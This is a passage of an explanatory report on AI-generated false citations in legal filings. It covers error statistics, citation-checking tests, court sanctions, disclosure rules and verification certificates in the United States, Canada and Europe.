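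The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Checking only that each case existed would miss nearly half of these errors. If chatbots now invent fewer cases but still misquote real ones, courts may catch fewer errors even if as many get through.

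The database covers decisions in which a court discussed AI-invented material. It was not meant to measure how often AI makes mistakes. Some of the decisions ended in a warning, and in a few, nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to obtain.

Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the database can't give an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, estimates one documented error for about every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023. That figure includes the many cases in which nobody used AI and omits the errors that nobody caught. Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases,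 all things considered".

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were invented. Such an audit doesn't depend on a reader noticing an error and complaining. Courts could audit a random sample of filings in the same way, and would learn more from it than from counting the cases in which somebody got caught.

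### Guardrails and professional duties

Hannigan and colleagues propose that developers build fact-checking into chatbots, compare answers with trusted sources and flag doubtful ones. Organisations would set rules, train staff, regularly audit chatbot-generated content and investigate failures openly. Users would check facts and speak up when something looked wrong. They recommend the strongest technical safeguards for automated and autonomous work.

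Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI can check citations. They planted five kinds of error in excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before chatbots became common, and let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web.

| Error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
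| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often omit the official ones. Newer models may do better on the other errors, but even GPT-5 would have been useful in Louisiana. If it had an independent 82.6% chance of catching each of the seven bad quotations, it would almost certainly have caught at least one, but it would have caught all seven only 26% of the time. A single warning is therefore enough only if the lawyer responds by checking every quotation, rather than correcting just the ones the program flagged. The Louisiana lawyer had already received a warning from a person and did not check the result.

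A federal rule that dates from 1937 requires American lawyers to make sure that what they file is factually and legally sound. In 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, said that court papers should contain no citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". It fined two lawyers $15,000 each for documents with more than two dozen false citations and misrepresentations.

This duty is the same however reliable the tool is. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance instead lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, much as Hannigan and colleagues recommend. The strict rule makes more sense for citations, because a lawyer who reads a case learns not only whether it exists but also whether it helps the client and how the other side might answer it.

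Penalties for breaking the rules vary widely. Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest, $110,204.38, came from a case in Oregon. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries.

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on organisations and developers. As adopted in 2024, it called on organisations that use AI to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". Its rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk have not yet begun to apply. They will require developers to design these systems so that their overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness may not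 be enough to prevent this bias.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law but does not mention chatbots that help lawyers write briefs, so the oversight rules would probably not have covered the Louisiana filing even in Europe. Judges also need oversight. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose order had cited a non-existent decision and statements by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used generative AI and that, according to the judge's court, the draft should never have been issued.

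### Labels and certificates

Some courts require people to disclose when they use AI, so the other side knows which documents to check carefully. The journalist Joe Patrice, a former lawyer, told KIOS that such labels will soon be useless because AI is becoming part of almost all the software lawyers use.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 briefs contain invented citations, and that all 20 were written with AI. If lawyers used AI for 100 briefs and labelled them, someone could find all 20 faulty briefs by checking those 100. If lawyers used it for 950, someone would have to check 950, and the labels would save almost no work. Labels would be more informative if lawyers used them to describe what the AI had done. The Alberta Utilities Commission, for instance, asks people to identify the paragraphs in which they used AI and explain how.

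Hardly anyone seems to comply with the disclosure requirement that Canada's Federal Court introduced in December 2023. Of almost 28,000 filings in 2024, only "three or four" declared the use of AI, the court's chief justice, Paul Crampton, said in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If people had used AI to write even 1% of the filings, there should have been about 280 declarations. Crampton also told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the people in the room raise their hands when someone at a conference asks who is using AI. The first time the court ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally for failing to disclose AI use, the amount was only $100.

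Some people may not realise they have anything to disclose. A British prosecutor cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Others have reason to keep quiet, because admitting to AI use invites suspicion. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, proposes that courts promise not to hold disclosure against anyone. Of the 249 bodies in that survey, 82 had rules or guidance on AI for the people appearing before them, and 19 required disclosure.

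Courts can instead ask for proof of checking, whether or not AI was involved. Since 2024, lawyers in Ontario who file a factum, or written argument, have had to include a signed statement that they are satisfied every authority it cites is authentic. Cassels, a Canadian law firm, quotes the rule and describes a lawyer who failed to follow it. In another case, decided by the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2026), a lawyer admitted that he had left out the statement and misdescribed the cases he cited. Signing the statement would not necessarily have exposed the misdescriptions, because an authentic case may still not support the argument.

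The Fifth Circuit considered requiring people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. It decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Courts can punish lawyers for false citations without such a rule, and the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for them in February 2026.

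### Do rules change behaviour?

Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations kept appearing after courts issued orders, professional bodies published guidance and lawyers took courses. In 2025 a federal court in Indiana said that smaller penalties had not been enough to deter lawyers. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

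These figures don't prove that rules have no effect. Lawyers were also using AI much more, so without the rules there might have been more false citations. In a survey that Nadia Hicks cites, 96% of law students and recent graduates working at firms in summer 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The fall in new cases during 2026 doesn't prove that rules work either, since chatbots improved at the same time.

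Repeat offenders are also poor evidence of how other lawyers respond to being caught. The lawyer in Mississippi and the one struck off in London did not learn enough from the first time they were caught, but lawyers who began checking their citations after a warning would have no reason to appear in the database again.

A better test would compare Canadian courts that introduced certificates with similar courts that did not. Researchers could take random samples of filings from both groups and measure the share of false citations before and after the change. They would need to count misquoted and misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. Otherwise, a rule could appear to work even if lawyers were only checking that cases exist and not reading them.

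### When one remedy makes another risk worse

To reduce ignorance, Hannigan and colleagues recommend building chatbots into routine decisions. This can increase the risk of routinisation, because each additional use produces output that a person has to check. A lawyer with ten hours a month for checking can spend two hours on each of five AI-assisted briefs, but only 15 minutes on each of 40. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that newer versions of ChatGPT produced more citations per document and cited less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify.

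A firm can avoid some of this conflict by choosing what to make routine. It could have lawyers ask a chatbot for the strongest objection to every brief they write. They can dismiss a weak objection in a few minutes, and a good one may reveal something they missed. Routinely asking the chatbot for quotations would require much more checking for a smaller benefit.

Strict checking rules can produce box-ticking. A lawyer who signs the same certificate on every document may stop thinking about what it says. Courts could ask for something harder to provide without checking the rulings, such as a link to each one and the number of the paragraph that supports the point. A chatbot could fill these in too, but a court clerk could then check a few in minutes. If seven of a brief's 20 quotations were false, checking three at random would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one of them. If only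 one were false, the chance would be 15%, so spot checks are better at catching careless work than isolated mistakes.

Sanctions also discourage only excessive trust in chatbots, since a court will rarely learn that a lawyer ignored a chatbot's correct suggestion and missed a useful precedent. Lawyers who fear a fine may stop using chatbots even for tasks where they would help, and much of the harm would fall on their clients.

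Harsh penalties can discourage people from admitting mistakes, which conflicts with Hannigan and colleagues' advice to investigate failures openly. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer found false citations before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. Some courts now reward honesty. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have given the lawyer it fined in February a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Macintosh Zheng found that few Canadian policies explain what to do after discovering one's own error. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board, however, tells people to correct the record as soon as they find a mistake.
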